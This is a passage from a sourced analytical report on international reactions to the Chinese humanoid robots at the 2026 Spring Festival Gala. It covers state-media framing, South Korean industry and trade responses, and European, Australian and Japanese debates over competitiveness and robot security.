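CGTN promoted its parent company's show with two round-ups of foreign reactions. The first draws on the Associated Press, CBS, Reuters, the British *Independent* and the Spanish *El Español*. The second adds *El Periódico*, also Spanish, *The Economist*, France 24 and Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao*. Neither quotes anyone expressing unease. The closest either comes is *Lianhe Zaobao*'s remark that some foreign internet users were stunned, which leads into a joke about the West being stuck in the Middle Ages.

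CGTN selected favourable coverage, which is normal in publicity, but it also made that coverage sound more favourable. Its first round-up said the Associated Press had described the robots as a clear signal of China's "prowess" in robotics as well as its push for more. When CGTN later quoted the agency directly, in its press release on the consumer market, the passage mentioned only "China's push to develop more advanced robots powered by improved AI capabilities", which describes an effort that could fail.

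CGTN's summary of a Reuters report also differs from the version that Pakistan's *Express Tribune* published. In that version, the drunken boxing scene shows innovations in coordination between robots and in getting up after a fall. CGTN's summary lists both but inserts "AI decision-making" between them, the ability for which the routine provides the least evidence. The summary also leaves out the report's opening reference to Beijing's push to dominate the industry and says Reuters presented the gala as a "window" into industrial policy. Linda Zhang then quoted the "window" phrase from CGTN as an example of how state media framed the show, although CGTN had attributed it to Reuters.

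The *Independent* may not be a separate source either. According to CGTN's summary, the newspaper described industrial strategy being turned into prime-time entertainment and a bet on automation to offset an ageing population. Both points appear in the Reuters report in nearly the same words. The newspaper probably drew on that report, in which case CGTN counted one opinion twice.

Xinhua wrote that China has drawn "admiration from abroad", but its article quotes only two foreigners. Owen Lewis, a "science enthusiast" on X, thought Unitree should organise a robot Olympics. Dominic Gorecky, a director of the Swiss Smart Factory, praised China's industrial ecosystem and its speed of development, but his quoted remarks do not mention the gala.

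Foreign outlets then republished these texts. The South African outlet Business Report ran CGTN's *Martial arts robots dazzle at 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) among its own news, with a credit in the last line. Pakistan's state news agency carried the Xinhua story. The Australian agency AAP hosted CGTN's press release *2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), which described international audiences tuning in from afar. Anyone searching for foreign coverage of the gala would find all three and could easily mistake them for the views of South African, Pakistani and Australian journalists.

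The pattern returned in October, when Global Times told Chinese readers that Unitree's new H2-X robot had left foreigners dumbstruck and cited posts as evidence. An American technology blogger thought a robot that lifts cars was much better than "the popcorn seller", meaning Tesla's Optimus, which had served popcorn at a Tesla restaurant. A Kuwaiti science blogger called Unitree crazy. Some French users wanted the robot to guard shops during riots. In the same article, Global Times reported that Unitree had labelled the car scene as filmed with props and "for reference only". The company had not explained whether the robot lifted the car unaided, so the robot may not have performed the feat that drew much of the foreign amazement.

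Chinese state media do report some bad news about the company. Two days after that article, Global Times reported the H2-X's failed flip in English and quoted Chinese users who disagreed about how much it mattered. One set of foreign posts and one frank report are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the original foreign reports are a better source for what people abroad thought of the robots. Most of the praise in CGTN's round-ups was probably sincere, but CGTN selected it, shortened it and in at least one case added to it.

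### Why humanlike machines can be unsettling

Psychologists have a well-known possible explanation for why some viewers found the performance "creepy." In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until they look almost but not quite human. Liking then drops sharply and recovers as the likeness becomes perfect. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley and predicted that movement would deepen it, so that a nearly human figure would be more unsettling when walking than when standing still.

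The evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed. Early experiments often used a computer to blend human and artificial faces and got inconsistent results, perhaps because the blends looked odd. Mathur and Reichling avoided this problem in a 2016 study in the journal *Cognition* by using the faces of 80 real robots. Likeability ratings dipped for faces that looked nearly but not fully human. The effect was similar in a game where participants decided how much money to entrust to each robot.

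Mori's prediction that movement deepens the valley matters more for a kung fu routine, but it has done worse in tests. In a 2014 study in the same journal, Piwek, McKay and Pollick tested it with full-body computer characters whose movements ranged from poor to natural. They found a valley when the characters stood still, but movement did not deepen it. Better movement made the characters more acceptable, including the one people had liked least as a still image. If the result carries over from animated figures to real machines, the G1's smoother motion in 2026 should have made it less eerie than the stiff dancers of 2025.

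The G1 is also unlikely to fall in the uncanny valley, because it has a blank visor instead of a face and nobody would mistake it for a person. Noetix's lifelike double of the actress Cai Ming was a better candidate for the uncanny valley than any other robot at the gala, but the alarmed posts that Daily Dot and Martin collected were about the kung fu robots. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the kung fu clip spread much more widely.

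A simpler explanation is that people were responding to what the robots were doing. They swung weapons in ranks near children, and Western audiences have watched films about dangerous robots for forty years. Three days before the gala, AP's *People — and robots — are getting ready to celebrate the Lunar New Year* (2026) described four humanoids, about 95 centimetres tall, rehearsing at a Beijing shopping mall and called them "cute".

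### What the reactions reveal about public feeling

None of this coverage cites an opinion survey, and no pollster appears to have asked people outside China about the gala robots. The available evidence consists of articles and posts that somebody picked because they were striking. It leaves out viewers who thought the routine was quite good but didn't post about it. Strong reactions get more attention on the platforms, and journalists then choose the strongest of those, so both "magical" and "our end is near" are more likely to be published than anything in between. Martin's headline described viewers as "both impressed and terrified", but the article doesn't establish how many felt either way or whether the same people felt both.

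Data on what people did would be better evidence of their reactions than quotations, but the available figures are Chinese and hard to interpret. CGTN reported that in the first two hours of the gala, searches for robots on an e-commerce platform rose by more than 300 percent and orders by 150 percent. It gave no starting numbers, so the number of orders may still have been small. The sponsors were also encouraging interest in robots that night. According to Linda Zhang, viewers who downloaded ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, could win a Unitree robot in a raffle.

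American television viewers saw the same machines in June, when eight G1s danced on *America's Got Talent* with Wu Yufei, a dancer from Sichuan. *Dance Dance Revolution* (The World of Chinese, 2026) describes the robots following him through Lady Gaga's "Abracadabra" and then landing a front flip together, which made the crowd gasp. The South China Morning Post headlined its report *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them* (Chow, 2026). Talent show audiences come to cheer, so neither their reaction nor the comments from users who wrote about the Terminator can be taken as representative of the American public.

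The June show offers a useful contrast because the G1s danced to a pop song and carried no swords. A researcher could randomly assign people to watch either the kung fu routine or the same flips without weapons or children, then ask how they felt about the robots. This would separate unease about the machines from unease about the staging, which is not possible with the February reactions.

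## South Korean reporting on the performance and on Chinese robots

South Korean coverage was admiring at first. On 17 February, The Asia Business Daily based its description of the routine largely on Chinese press reports and Unitree's statements, and took its subheading from Wang's remark that humanoid robots exist to serve people. It added that the H1, the model in the 2025 folk dance, had sold out on the Chinese shopping site JD.com as soon as pre-orders opened, but did not say how many were for sale. The article did not mention a threat to South Korea or anyone else.

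The tone had changed by 25 February, when the business daily Financial News published a column by its international editor. In *Survival Strategy in the Nutcracker*, Lee (2026) compared South Korea to a nut squeezed between two great powers. Lee wrote that China's "Red Tech" and the changed strategy of the United States both point at the country "like a dagger". The column describes economic threats from US tariffs and supply-chain blockades, and from China's manufacturing capacity and ambition to set the world's technical standards. It does not discuss spying or armed robots.

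Lee opens with the gala and names the H1 as the robot on stage, although Unitree says the G1 and H2 performed. The mistake does not affect the column's main evidence, an assessment of 50 strategic technologies by South Korea's science ministry. The ministry found South Korea ahead of China in only six, down from 17 in 2022. With the United States set at 100, China scored 91.3 and South Korea 82.7. These scores are for 2024, before any Unitree humanoid had performed at the gala.

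### Why the subject matters so much in South Korea

On 4 March two newspapers covered Chinese robots at length. The Asia Business Daily's *Current Status of South Korea’s Robot Software Competitiveness* called South Korea's robot software industry "sandwiched" between the United States and China, and cited the same ministry assessment's estimates of how many years each country trails the United States.

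| Field | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, communications and software | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| AI | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Advanced robotics and manufacturing | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |

By these estimates, South Korea is a year behind China in robotics. The newspaper blamed a shortage of training data and the lack of a Korean AI model built to control a robot's movements. It also noted that Korean companies have no shared operating system for robots, so each must work on its own.

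The other article, The Korea Times' *China increases presence in Korea's advanced robot market*, covered robots already on sale. On 30 January, two weeks before the gala, the discount chain Emart opened a robot shop in its Yeongdeungpo store in Seoul. It priced Unitree's G1 humanoid at 30 million won (about $20,500) and its Go2 robot dog at 3.99 million won. The shop drew crowds, but by early March, after the gala, most models had sold fewer than ten units, and Emart had reportedly sold only one Go2.

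Chinese companies do much better with simpler machines. The Korea Times cited an industry association's estimate that they hold over 70 percent of the South Korean market for service robots, such as restaurant servers, and 54 percent of the market for robot vacuum cleaners. Korean manufacturers therefore have reason to fear losing their home market for humanoids too.

South Korea also has a strong competitor in humanoid robots to protect. Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid Atlas, and in January it gave a demonstration at a Las Vegas trade show in which Atlas moved parts. This was closer to factory work than anything in *WuBOT*, though it was also a demonstration. In *Humanoid dominance*, a Korea Herald article from November, Byun (2026) compared Hyundai's alliances with technology companies to China's tight network of robot makers and argued that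 the contest now depends less on hardware than on the wider network of companies.

Korean robot makers also depend on Chinese suppliers. The Korea Times reported that South Korea makes only about 40 percent of its robot parts and materials, while China makes more than half of its key components, including the gears and motor systems that move a robot's joints. *No Domestic Robot Industry Ecosystem... Heavy Reliance on China*, a September 2025 article in The Asia Business Daily, reported a warning from experts that China's robot industry could absorb South Korea's. It put a Chinese state fund at about 188 trillion won and South Korea's support for its humanoid alliance at just over 1 trillion won.

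Because of this dependence, a Korean company may compete with Unitree for customers while buying motors from the same suppliers that make Unitree's robots cheap. If it stopped buying from them, its own costs would rise first.

### Spying and soldiers in the Korean coverage

Neither 4 March article mentioned spying, hacking or military use. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, relayed a 28 March report that likewise treated US-China rivalry as a contest of scale and technology. The danger these March reports describe is that South Korea will lose an industry or come to depend on Chinese supply chains. Their evidence on market shares, parts and technology rankings is relevant to that danger, but not to whether a G1 sends data to China.

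Matthew Malchano, a vice president at the Korean-owned company Boston Dynamics, testified in Washington on 17 March at a hearing on the security risks of robots and AI from companies linked to China, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026). Boston Dynamics knows a great deal about robots, but it competes with Unitree and would gain if American customers had to buy elsewhere.

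The Korean press had linked China's robot industry to war three months before the gala. In November 2025, *China Becomes No. 1 in Robotics... Robots Appear in Taiwan Landing Drills*, an Asia Business Daily talk show hosted by the journalist Soh Jongseop, moved from China's share of the world robot market to its spending on military robots. Its headline cited the use of combat robots in drills for a landing on Taiwan, which is much better evidence of what an army wants than a stage routine is. The newspaper's later report on the boy kicked in Xinjiang was about accidental injury rather than war.

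### Duties and partnerships on the same day in March

On 26 March the Korea Trade Commission decided to impose anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices) on Chinese and Japanese robots. *South Korea has decided to impose tariffs on Japanese and Chinese robots* (2026), a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, gives the rates as 15.96 to 19.85 percent for Chinese robots and 17.45 to 18.64 percent for Japanese ones.

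The duties cover industrial robots, specifically jointed arms with four or more axes of movement, which factories use for jobs like welding and lifting. They do not cover humanoids, so the decision did not raise the price of Emart's G1. The commission had been investigating since May 2025, after a complaint from HD Hyundai Robotics and four other companies, so the gala did not prompt its decision. HD Hyundai is a separate group from Hyundai Motor, which owns Boston Dynamics.

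The rates also show that this was a trade measure. Japanese manufacturers face almost the same duties as Chinese ones, although South Korean officials do not suspect Japan of spying through factory robots.

The duties may not help Korean manufacturers much either. An HD Hyundai official said that Chinese companies were selling at nearly 60 percent below Korean prices. At that discount, if a Korean arm costs 100 million won, a Chinese one costs about 40 million. A rough calculation that applies the highest duty to the whole selling price raises this to about 48 million, still less than half the Korean price. The duty would matter more for products with a smaller price gap.

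On the same day, Korean and Chinese robotics companies met at a technology forum in Beijing to discuss working together. Caixin Global's *China, South Korea Robotics Firms Explore Embodied AI Cooperation* (2026) attributed their interest to warmer relations under South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. Kim Tae-yong, head of the Korean logistics company Rovigos, said his company had signed a memorandum of understanding with JD.com to design warehouse systems and was also working with Unitree. He hoped to work with Chinese partners to develop AI software for dispatching goods and to sell it worldwide.

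The forum was modest. According to Global Neighbours' *China, South Korea Robotics Firms Explore Embodied AI Cooperation*, which carries a fuller version of the report, five Korean companies took part and none of them made humanoids. Their work included navigation robots for blind people, medical diagnosis and quality inspection. A memorandum of understanding is only a statement of intent. These companies had little to lose from Unitree's success and could gain from cheap Chinese hardware, whereas HD Hyundai Robotics competes directly with Chinese manufacturers. The duties and the partnerships are compatible because different companies wanted them.

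### Chinese humanoids look for work in Korea

By May the Korean press was treating the arrival of Chinese humanoids as a trend. *中 휴머노이드 기업 韓 접점 확대* (2026), in the technology daily ETNews, reported that AgiBot had begun trials at manufacturing sites with a Korean partner, while Unitree was offering cheap humanoids for research, teaching and company trials. It suggested that Chinese companies might use South Korea as a test bed before expanding elsewhere, and reported growing fears that they would erode the young Korean industry. A new manufacturer needs its first customers so that it can collect data and show later customers a working example, and a cheaper rival can take those first customers away.

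In *中 휴머노이드 톱10 중 8곳, 韓 진출 채비…KC·상표·판매망 확보*, published by ETNews on 12 October, 김 (2026) found that eight of China's ten best-selling humanoid makers had at least one product certification, trademark or sales outlet in South Korea. A company can register a trademark without selling any robots, so certification is stronger evidence that it plans to enter the market. Unitree obtained certification for the G1 in December 2025, two months before the gala, in its own name rather than through a Korean importer. AgiBot certified its X2 Ultra in April 2026 and signed an exclusive partnership with the Korean company IL ten days later.

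The certificate is the radio part of KC, South Korea's mandatory product mark. UBTech adjusted its robots' communications modules and radio frequencies to meet KC requirements. The mark does not show that anyone has checked a robot for backdoors.

In the Korea Times article *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI*, Chen (2026) reports customs data showing that China exported 96.45 million yuan worth of "intelligent bionic robots", a category that includes humanoids and robot dogs, to South Korea in the first seven months of the year. Only the United States and Japan bought more. The average robot in this category cost about 77,000 yuan worldwide. At that price, South Korea would have received around 1,250 machines. The true number could be quite different if Korean buyers preferred cheap robot dogs or expensive humanoids, but Emart can have sold very few of them.

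The buyers seem to be mostly institutions. ETNews' *수요 확대 中 휴머노이드, 유지보수 꼼꼼히 따져야* (2026) reported in November that demand had spread from universities and research institutes to vocational high schools and ordinary companies, which wanted the robots for teaching, research and exhibitions. The newspaper warned that South Korea has few people who can repair the robots and that owners may struggle to get help with the software.

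Some manufacturers want their robots in factories as well as schools and showrooms. In July UBTech announced a trial of humanoids on a car-parts production line with two Korean companies, Duksan JM Robotics and AJIN Industrial. In October Sean Qin, its overseas head for commercial robots, told Chen that several UBTech models were being tested on site in South Korea, but he didn't give the models, locations or results. The trial is evidence that a Korean supplier thinks humanoids are worth trying, but judging their usefulness would require knowing how many parts they handled and how often a person had to step in.

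Other plans are at an even earlier stage. Anyverse Dynamics, a Beijing start-up, is working with the Korean coffee chain Hollys on robots that serve drinks and clear tables. In October it was still testing them at a Beijing café and hoped to begin in Korean cafés before the end of the year. A robot theme park in Seoul did buy UBTech's lifelike U1 for about 170,000 yuan, but theme parks, like the gala's producers, pay for robots as entertainment.

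### Two humanoids at the National Assembly

On 6 October, Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the governing Democratic Party, had two Chinese robots, one from Unitree and one from AgiBot, walk into a parliamentary audit of the science ministry. He described visiting a Beijing site where hundreds of robots were practising tasks and collecting data, according to 안 (2026) in *국감장에 등장한 中 휴머노이드…배경훈 "피지컬AI 생태계 경쟁력 만들 것*. He said that China had 160 companies making complete humanoids and more than 600 supplying key parts, while only 53 of Korea's 2,814 AI companies made hardware such as humanoids.

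The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted that he did not know how many Chinese manufacturers there were. He promised to build up South Korea's strength in data, robots and AI models. The whole exchange was about competitiveness, and 안 records no question about what the robots' sensors might pick up in the room. Members of the US Congress who want to ban Unitree's robots would probably not bring one to a hearing to discuss competitiveness.

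A few days later the Chinese newspaper Global Times replied to Korean coverage of the audit in *China's rapid progress in robotics offers South Korea opportunities* (2026), arguing that every humanoid needs memory chips, which Samsung and SK Hynix make. It cited a forecast, taken from South Korea's Chosun Daily, that demand for these chips in humanoids would grow more than twentyfold by 2030. This is a fair point about chipmakers, but it offers no reassurance to Korean companies that want to sell robots.

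The government is responding to Chinese competition by spending money and setting high targets. Chen reports that it has proposed spending 3.1 trillion won on "physical AI" (the usual Korean term for embodied AI) in 2027, more than three times this year's amount. Xinhua's *韓 AI 전문가 "AI·로봇 분야 한·중 협력 확대 기대* (2026) quotes Kim Jae-hwan, a director of the Korean robot industry association, as saying that the country aims to make 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028 and that public bodies will buy 1,000 a year.

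The production target looks very ambitious. The Korea Times put global humanoid robot shipments in 2025 at about 18,600, and the planned public purchases would account for only one in thirty of the robots South Korea hopes to build. Speaking at a robot conference in Beijing, Kim also told Xinhua that China had an overwhelming lead and that prospects for cooperation were good. As a Chinese state agency, Xinhua had an interest in publishing this, but Kim probably meant it, since many Korean companies would benefit from cooperation.

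### What Korean suppliers may gain from American restrictions

On 28 July the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs to its Covered List of equipment that it judges a national security risk. Korean business reporters mostly asked who would profit. Nam (2026), in *US scrutiny of foreign robots, parts likely to benefit Korean makers*, expected LG Innotek and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to benefit as robot makers looked for alternatives to Chinese parts. LG Innotek is the sole supplier of vision modules for the Figure 03, an American humanoid, and is developing a vision system for Atlas with Boston Dynamics. Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes camera modules and ceramic capacitors, tiny components that steady the current in circuits. A humanoid needs at least five camera modules and more than 10,000 capacitors.

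An analyst at KB Securities told Nam that data security would become a criterion for choosing a robot's vision components. The Korean coverage rarely treats security as more than an American concern, and even in this exception it presents security as a selling point.

ZDNet Korea's *美, 中로봇 수입금지…"韓, 중장기 반사이익 기대"* (2026) was more cautious. The American rule covers complete humanoids and robot dogs, but the leading Korean robot companies mostly make industrial arms, robots that work beside people on assembly lines, and parts, so they gain little unless Washington extends the rule. Doosan Robotics would be well placed if it did, because more than half its second-quarter sales came from North America. But those sales had already risen 127 percent in a year before the restriction, helped by the purchase of an American automation company. An industry official also told Nam that robot makers had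 begun avoiding Chinese suppliers before the rule, so it will be difficult to tell how much of any future growth the rule caused.

The rule could also hurt Korean companies. It formally applies to all foreign manufacturers, and ROBOTIS, a Korean maker of robot joints, was seeking American certification for a humanoid platform when the rule came into force. Many non-Chinese suppliers were expected to get exemptions, however, according to a Reuters report cited by ZDNet Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *A 2-Meter Jump Is Just the Beginning* says South Korea has an opening, but only if its companies catch up on price and production and meet American demands on supply chains and data. The supply-chain demands could be hard to meet because the Korean industry gets so many of its parts from China. If Washington starts checking where a robot's motors come from, some Korean robots could fail the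 same test as Unitree's.

### Official guidance on Chinese devices

South Korea has not imposed a restriction like the American one, and its official warnings have focused on other devices. In September 2025, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the Korea Consumer Agency published tests of six robot vacuum cleaners against 40 security criteria. The Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums* reported that some of the Chinese models had flaws that could expose their owners' privacy, while Samsung's and LG's did relatively well. The tests found that outsiders might be able to access the cameras, but did not find that the manufacturers were spying.

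Korean law does little to make companies fix such flaws. 류 (2026), in *사물인터넷(IoT) 활용 갈수록 늘어나는 데”…보안인증 의무화 논의 시급*, reported in July that a 2020 law obliges makers and importers of connected devices to protect information, but that the government had still not set a minimum standard. The law also has no procedure for ordering improvements, so officials can warn people about an insecure vacuum cleaner but have no clear way under this law to make the manufacturer repair it.

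South Korea's National Intelligence Service issued broader guidance in October 2026. According to ETNews' *中 커넥티드카 경보…국가보안시설 문턱 높였다* (2026), it told ministries, local governments and public bodies to tighten security for connected devices with cameras at sensitive sites, including military bases, airports and nuclear power stations. The main worry was that Chinese-made cars could send out video and precise locations. The guidance also covers smart glasses, and officials described the category broadly enough that it would seem to include a G1 with a camera and a network connection.

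An agency official called the guidance a preventive measure against leaks, and the newspaper reported no case in which a car or robot had leaked anything. The guidance applies only to sensitive sites, so a vocational school that buys a G1 does not have to do anything differently.

*피지컬AI도 보안 비상…상용 로봇 3종서 38개 취약점 발견* (김, 2026) reported that in June a researcher from ETRI, a state electronics institute, cited 38 flaws in three commercial robots. Edaily's *'로봇 해킹' 피해 얼마나 클까…보안기준 마련* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Korea Internet & Security Agency will stage simulated attacks on the robot industry in 2027 and study how much economic damage real ones could do. This work may provide more direct evidence about robots. The results should be more relevant to humanoids than those for vacuum cleaners, because someone who takes over a robot with arms and legs can do more than watch through its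 camera.

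## Responses in Europe, Australia and Japan

Germany, like South Korea, has its own robotics industry to protect. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, toured Unitree in Hangzhou for an hour on 26 February, ten days after the gala and on the last day of his first official visit to China. *German Chancellor visits Unitree Robotics in Hangzhou to explore tech collaboration* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Wang presented the G1, the H2 and a four-legged robot called the As2, and that the live demonstrations included boxing, dancing and martial arts. China Daily (2026) reported that the martial arts routine was the one from the gala, though it mistakenly called the performers four-legged.

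In a photo series on the trip, the German Chancellor's office wrote that the robots "jump, dance and even fight" and that such models can also help with household chores. Unitree's founder, Wang, has been more cautious about chores. According to Zhang in The Conversation, Wang thinks homes vary too widely for a single robot "brain" to handle them all easily.

On 27 February, shortly after returning from China, Merz said that Germany was "simply no longer productive enough" and that a four-day week would not sustain its prosperity. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) called him "visibly rattled" and presented the remark as a response to the Unitree tour. But according to CGTN's *Merz says Germany must 'work harder,' cites China after official visit* (2026), Merz said only that the trip had reinforced his view. He had said much the same in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and again in early January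 (DW, *CDU, Merz target 'lifestyle part-time' work in Germany*, 2026). The robots may have given him a vivid example to support a view he already held.

The robots are also an odd example for Merz's argument. Productivity usually means output per hour worked, and Fortune reported that Germany's has been nearly flat since 2009. A longer working week would increase total output without improving productivity, whereas a robot that did useful work would improve it. In *What Germany can learn from “China Speed”*, Kirsch and Mühlhahn (2026) replied to Merz that China's pace comes from quick decisions and efficient infrastructure, not longer hours.

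Merz complained to his hosts about trade. *Germany’s Merz says challenges remain as he concludes inaugural China trip* (Rinke, 2026) reports that he criticised overcapacity among Chinese exporters, meaning that they make more than the market wants. Germany's trade deficit with China reached a record 89 billion euros in 2025, according to *Merz in China* (Hallam, Vaid and Ford, 2026). Neither report mentions Merz asking what Unitree's robots might record or whether an army might use them.

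### What analysts made of the visit

Two research institutes thought Merz had more to worry about than trade. *Assertiveness in retreat. Merz visits China* (Gibadło, Kozaczyńska and Uznańska, 2026), a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, described the robot show as "technology diplomacy". It argued that Beijing wants to tie German companies to Chinese technology so that Berlin becomes less willing to support a confrontational EU policy. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from cars, and a dependence on Chinese humanoids would be new. BMW and Mercedes-Benz already work with the Chinese company Momenta on driving software, and the deals the commentary names from the visit concern cars, climate policy and aircraft.

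*Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Merz was impressed but "should have been scared". It argues that Europe has few companies whose robots can match Chinese ones on ability and price, so European businesses will buy abroad. Airbus, for example, has agreed to use UBTech's humanoids on its production lines. The commentary argues that if robots then become essential to factories and infrastructure, the exporting country could cut off supplies, or install backdoors and kill switches to monitor its customers or shut down their operations.

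The last step is still a long way off, although the first has begun. According to Zvenyhorodskyi, companies sold just over 13,000 such robots worldwide in 2025, and the most optimistic forecasters expect sales of ten million a year within a decade, a more than 700-fold increase. Switching off a few hundred research robots would not paralyse a European economy. Zvenyhorodskyi presents a kill switch as something exporters could install, and offers no evidence that a Chinese manufacturer has done so.

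His argument is still useful because it connects the fear of losing the industry with the fear about security, which usually call for different remedies. If Europe lost its robot industry, the security problem would be harder to solve, since a port authority that distrusted Chinese robots would have nothing else to buy. He therefore proposes that Europe keep enough capacity to make its own robots for sensitive uses, such as government operations and critical logistics, and accept imports elsewhere. He also wants governments to examine foreign takeovers of companies that make key parts. Merz, by contrast, encouraged Chinese companies to invest in Germany, according to Gibadło and colleagues.

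### Should Europe be worried?

Euronews had asked this question in a headline on 21 February, before Merz's trip. The article, Min's *China showcases humanoid martial arts robots*, named only one expert, Hans Liwång, a professor of systems science for defence and security at the Swedish Defence University. He said Europe should pay attention but need not be alarmed.

Liwång thought armies and security services would probably find some use for robots shaped like people or animals, because such robots can deal with cars, stairs and doors built for humans. But he said the shape matters much less than whether the robot's "well-developed logic" can cope with an unpredictable environment. He also said a rehearsed show reveals little about the state of the technology and probably makes it look more advanced than it is. His assessment is fair for military use, but it gives too little credit to the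 balance and reliability the robots showed in the live broadcast.

The article then moved from armies to prices and supply chains, which Euronews also covered in its 5 March follow-up, *Is Europe losing the robotics race to China, and does it matter?* (Crowcroft, 2026). Crowcroft interviewed three people in the business. Rodion Shishkov, whose company All3 makes robots for construction sites, said he has to fight for tens of millions of euros while a similar American company can raise billions. He complained that investors prefer humanoids even where another machine would do the job better, such as an excavator for digging a huge hole.

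Andrei Danescu, head of the warehouse robotics company Dexory, said that Merz's trip risked presenting a serious technology race as a "beauty contest". He cares more about whether a robot solves a real problem, and pointed to robot arms in factories and surgical assistants in hospitals. Shishkov and Danescu both sell robots that are not humanoids, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is still a good one. Europe could lose the contest to build acrobatic humanoids and still keep a healthy robotics industry, provided that humanoids don't become good enough to replace specialised machines.

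Sam Baker, an investor at the venture capital firm Planet A, was the most pessimistic about hardware. He said it would be naive to expect independence from Chinese supply chains, and saw more room for European companies in software and data. Caixin's *Chinese Robotics Startups Push Into Europe as Industry Seeks Scale* (2026) reported that Chinese start-ups were also looking in Europe for real-world data to improve their robots, as well as for partners and distributors. Unitree, AgiBot and MagicLab exhibited at a trade fair in Barcelona that week. A European factory that hosts a Chinese company's trial may therefore be helping it with data, an area in which Europe still hopes to compete.

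### Industrial signal or advertisement?

Marina Zhang, an associate professor at the University of Technology Sydney, made the best-developed case for taking the gala seriously as economic evidence. In The Conversation on 25 February she called it an industrial signal, and in The Diplomat on 13 March she argued that Merz's visit had strengthened this interpretation. She conceded that the show "did not prove humanoids are 'ready for prime time'". In her view, the gala was a public stress test, and China's strength is that its dense supplier networks then make the next version cheaper and more reliable. She compares this with electric vehicles, which foreigners underestimated until China was making them at scale.

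But an advertiser would also want viewers to come away with this impression. A display is good evidence of an industry's strength only if a weaker industry could not have staged it. The gala partly meets this standard, because money alone does not make 24 robots land together. However, one excellent company with three months to rehearse could have staged the same routine in a country with almost no robot industry.

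Zhang responds that the industry is broad, since four companies appeared at the gala and China has more than 150 humanoid makers. The lineup is weak evidence of that breadth, because the cost reportedly kept away AgiBot, which sold more humanoids than Unitree in 2025 by the count Crowcroft cites.

Evidence from outside the theatre is more helpful, but mixed. In mid-2026, China's humanoid industry was still struggling to sell robots to customers who would put them to work. Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, found that manufacturers had trouble finding buyers. Most of Unitree's humanoids had gone to universities and laboratories, according to a June news report carried in World Trade Scanner's *China Overtakes Japan as Global Leader in Robotics*. UBTech told the reporters that its factory robots were about 30 percent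 as efficient as human workers and that it hoped to reach 50 percent within the year. At 30 percent, a robot working around the clock would do about seven hours of human work a day. That could be worth paying for if the robot were cheap and rarely broke down, but it is far less than the gala suggested to many viewers.

China looks very strong on the other test, which is whether foreign competitors can manage without Chinese parts. A Bank of America analyst said in the same report that building a humanoid without them had become nearly impossible, and that Tesla still gets at least 70 percent of its components from Chinese manufacturers.

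Zhang notes that Chinese parts makers also rely on Japanese and European machine tools, and that robot companies rely on the American chip maker Nvidia for software and simulation. Zhang is largely right about the industry, but most of the supporting facts did not come from the gala.

The show was a better signal of the government's priorities. In March, Premier Li Qiang's annual report to parliament listed embodied AI among the industries of the future, and officials published a national system of standards for humanoids. Li's March 2025 report had already named embodied AI, although Zhang describes the 2026 listing as the first time it had its own category in such a document. Anyone who followed Chinese policy knew of this priority before the gala, but the performance made it known to people who don't read government reports.

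Zhang's advice to Australia is mostly economic. She wants the country to back specialised robots for mining, farming and elderly care instead of trying to match China in humanoids. She identifies three gaps in Australian policy: safety standards and liability, the screening of suppliers, and reliance on imported parts. The screening would address spying and hacking by checking a robot's cyber risks and data practices before it enters a hospital, port or care home. This is milder than an outright ban and better matched to the risk, because a robot in a port can do more damage than one in a toy shop. Zhang is one academic and does not speak for the Australian government.

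### Japan and its lost lead

Japan had more reason than Australia to feel overtaken, because Honda had introduced its famous walking humanoid, Asimo, in 2000. Kageyama (2026) wrote in *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*, for the Associated Press, that the "big stars now were clearly the Chinese" at the Humanoids Summit, a trade conference that opened in Tokyo on 28 May. Tim Hornyak, who has written a book on Japanese robots, told her that China had "already stolen their lunch". He blamed the "Galapagos syndrome", in which Japanese products develop in isolation and then fail to sell abroad.

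Others in Japan were calmer. An engineer at Honda, which was demonstrating a robotic hand that can thread a needle, said the company's technology was more durable and powerful than rival products. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a professor at Osaka University who built a robot double of himself, thought Japan would be the ideal place to use robots because its people accept them. Even if he is right, Japanese manufacturers would not benefit if the robots came from Chinese companies such as Unitree.

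The conference offered some evidence that they will. Unitree's dancing robot drew the largest crowds, according to World Trade Scanner, and two Japanese companies used Unitree machines to demonstrate their own software. Investors advised Japanese companies to look for niches, since they could not compete on price. Chinese models outnumbered Japanese ones by about three to one, according to humanoid.guide's *Chinese humanoid robots put Japan on back foot in Tokyo*, which relays an account from IEEE Spectrum. The ratio reflects which companies brought robots to a trade fair, which is partly a matter of marketing.

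Xiaoli Chen, a director at Unitree, said that the company had received a lot of attention, "but this is not productivity", and that getting robots to do long jobs in complicated environments remained an unsolved problem.

The Japanese discussion was about losing an industry. Kageyama's report does not mention spying, even where the subject would have come up naturally. The Tokyo company GMO is using Unitree robotics to develop a humanoid with cameras for eyes that will handle Japan Airlines cargo at an airport. South Korea's intelligence service lists airports among the sites where public bodies should be careful with Chinese devices that carry cameras. Speakers at a conference for robot companies, some of which depend on Chinese hardware, are unlikely to raise that concern, so its absence in Tokyo does not show that Japanese officials are untroubled.

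### What EU law requires of a connected robot

European politicians and business people talked mainly about industry after the gala, but the EU had recently passed two laws that deal with hacking and injury. Both cover far more than humanoids.

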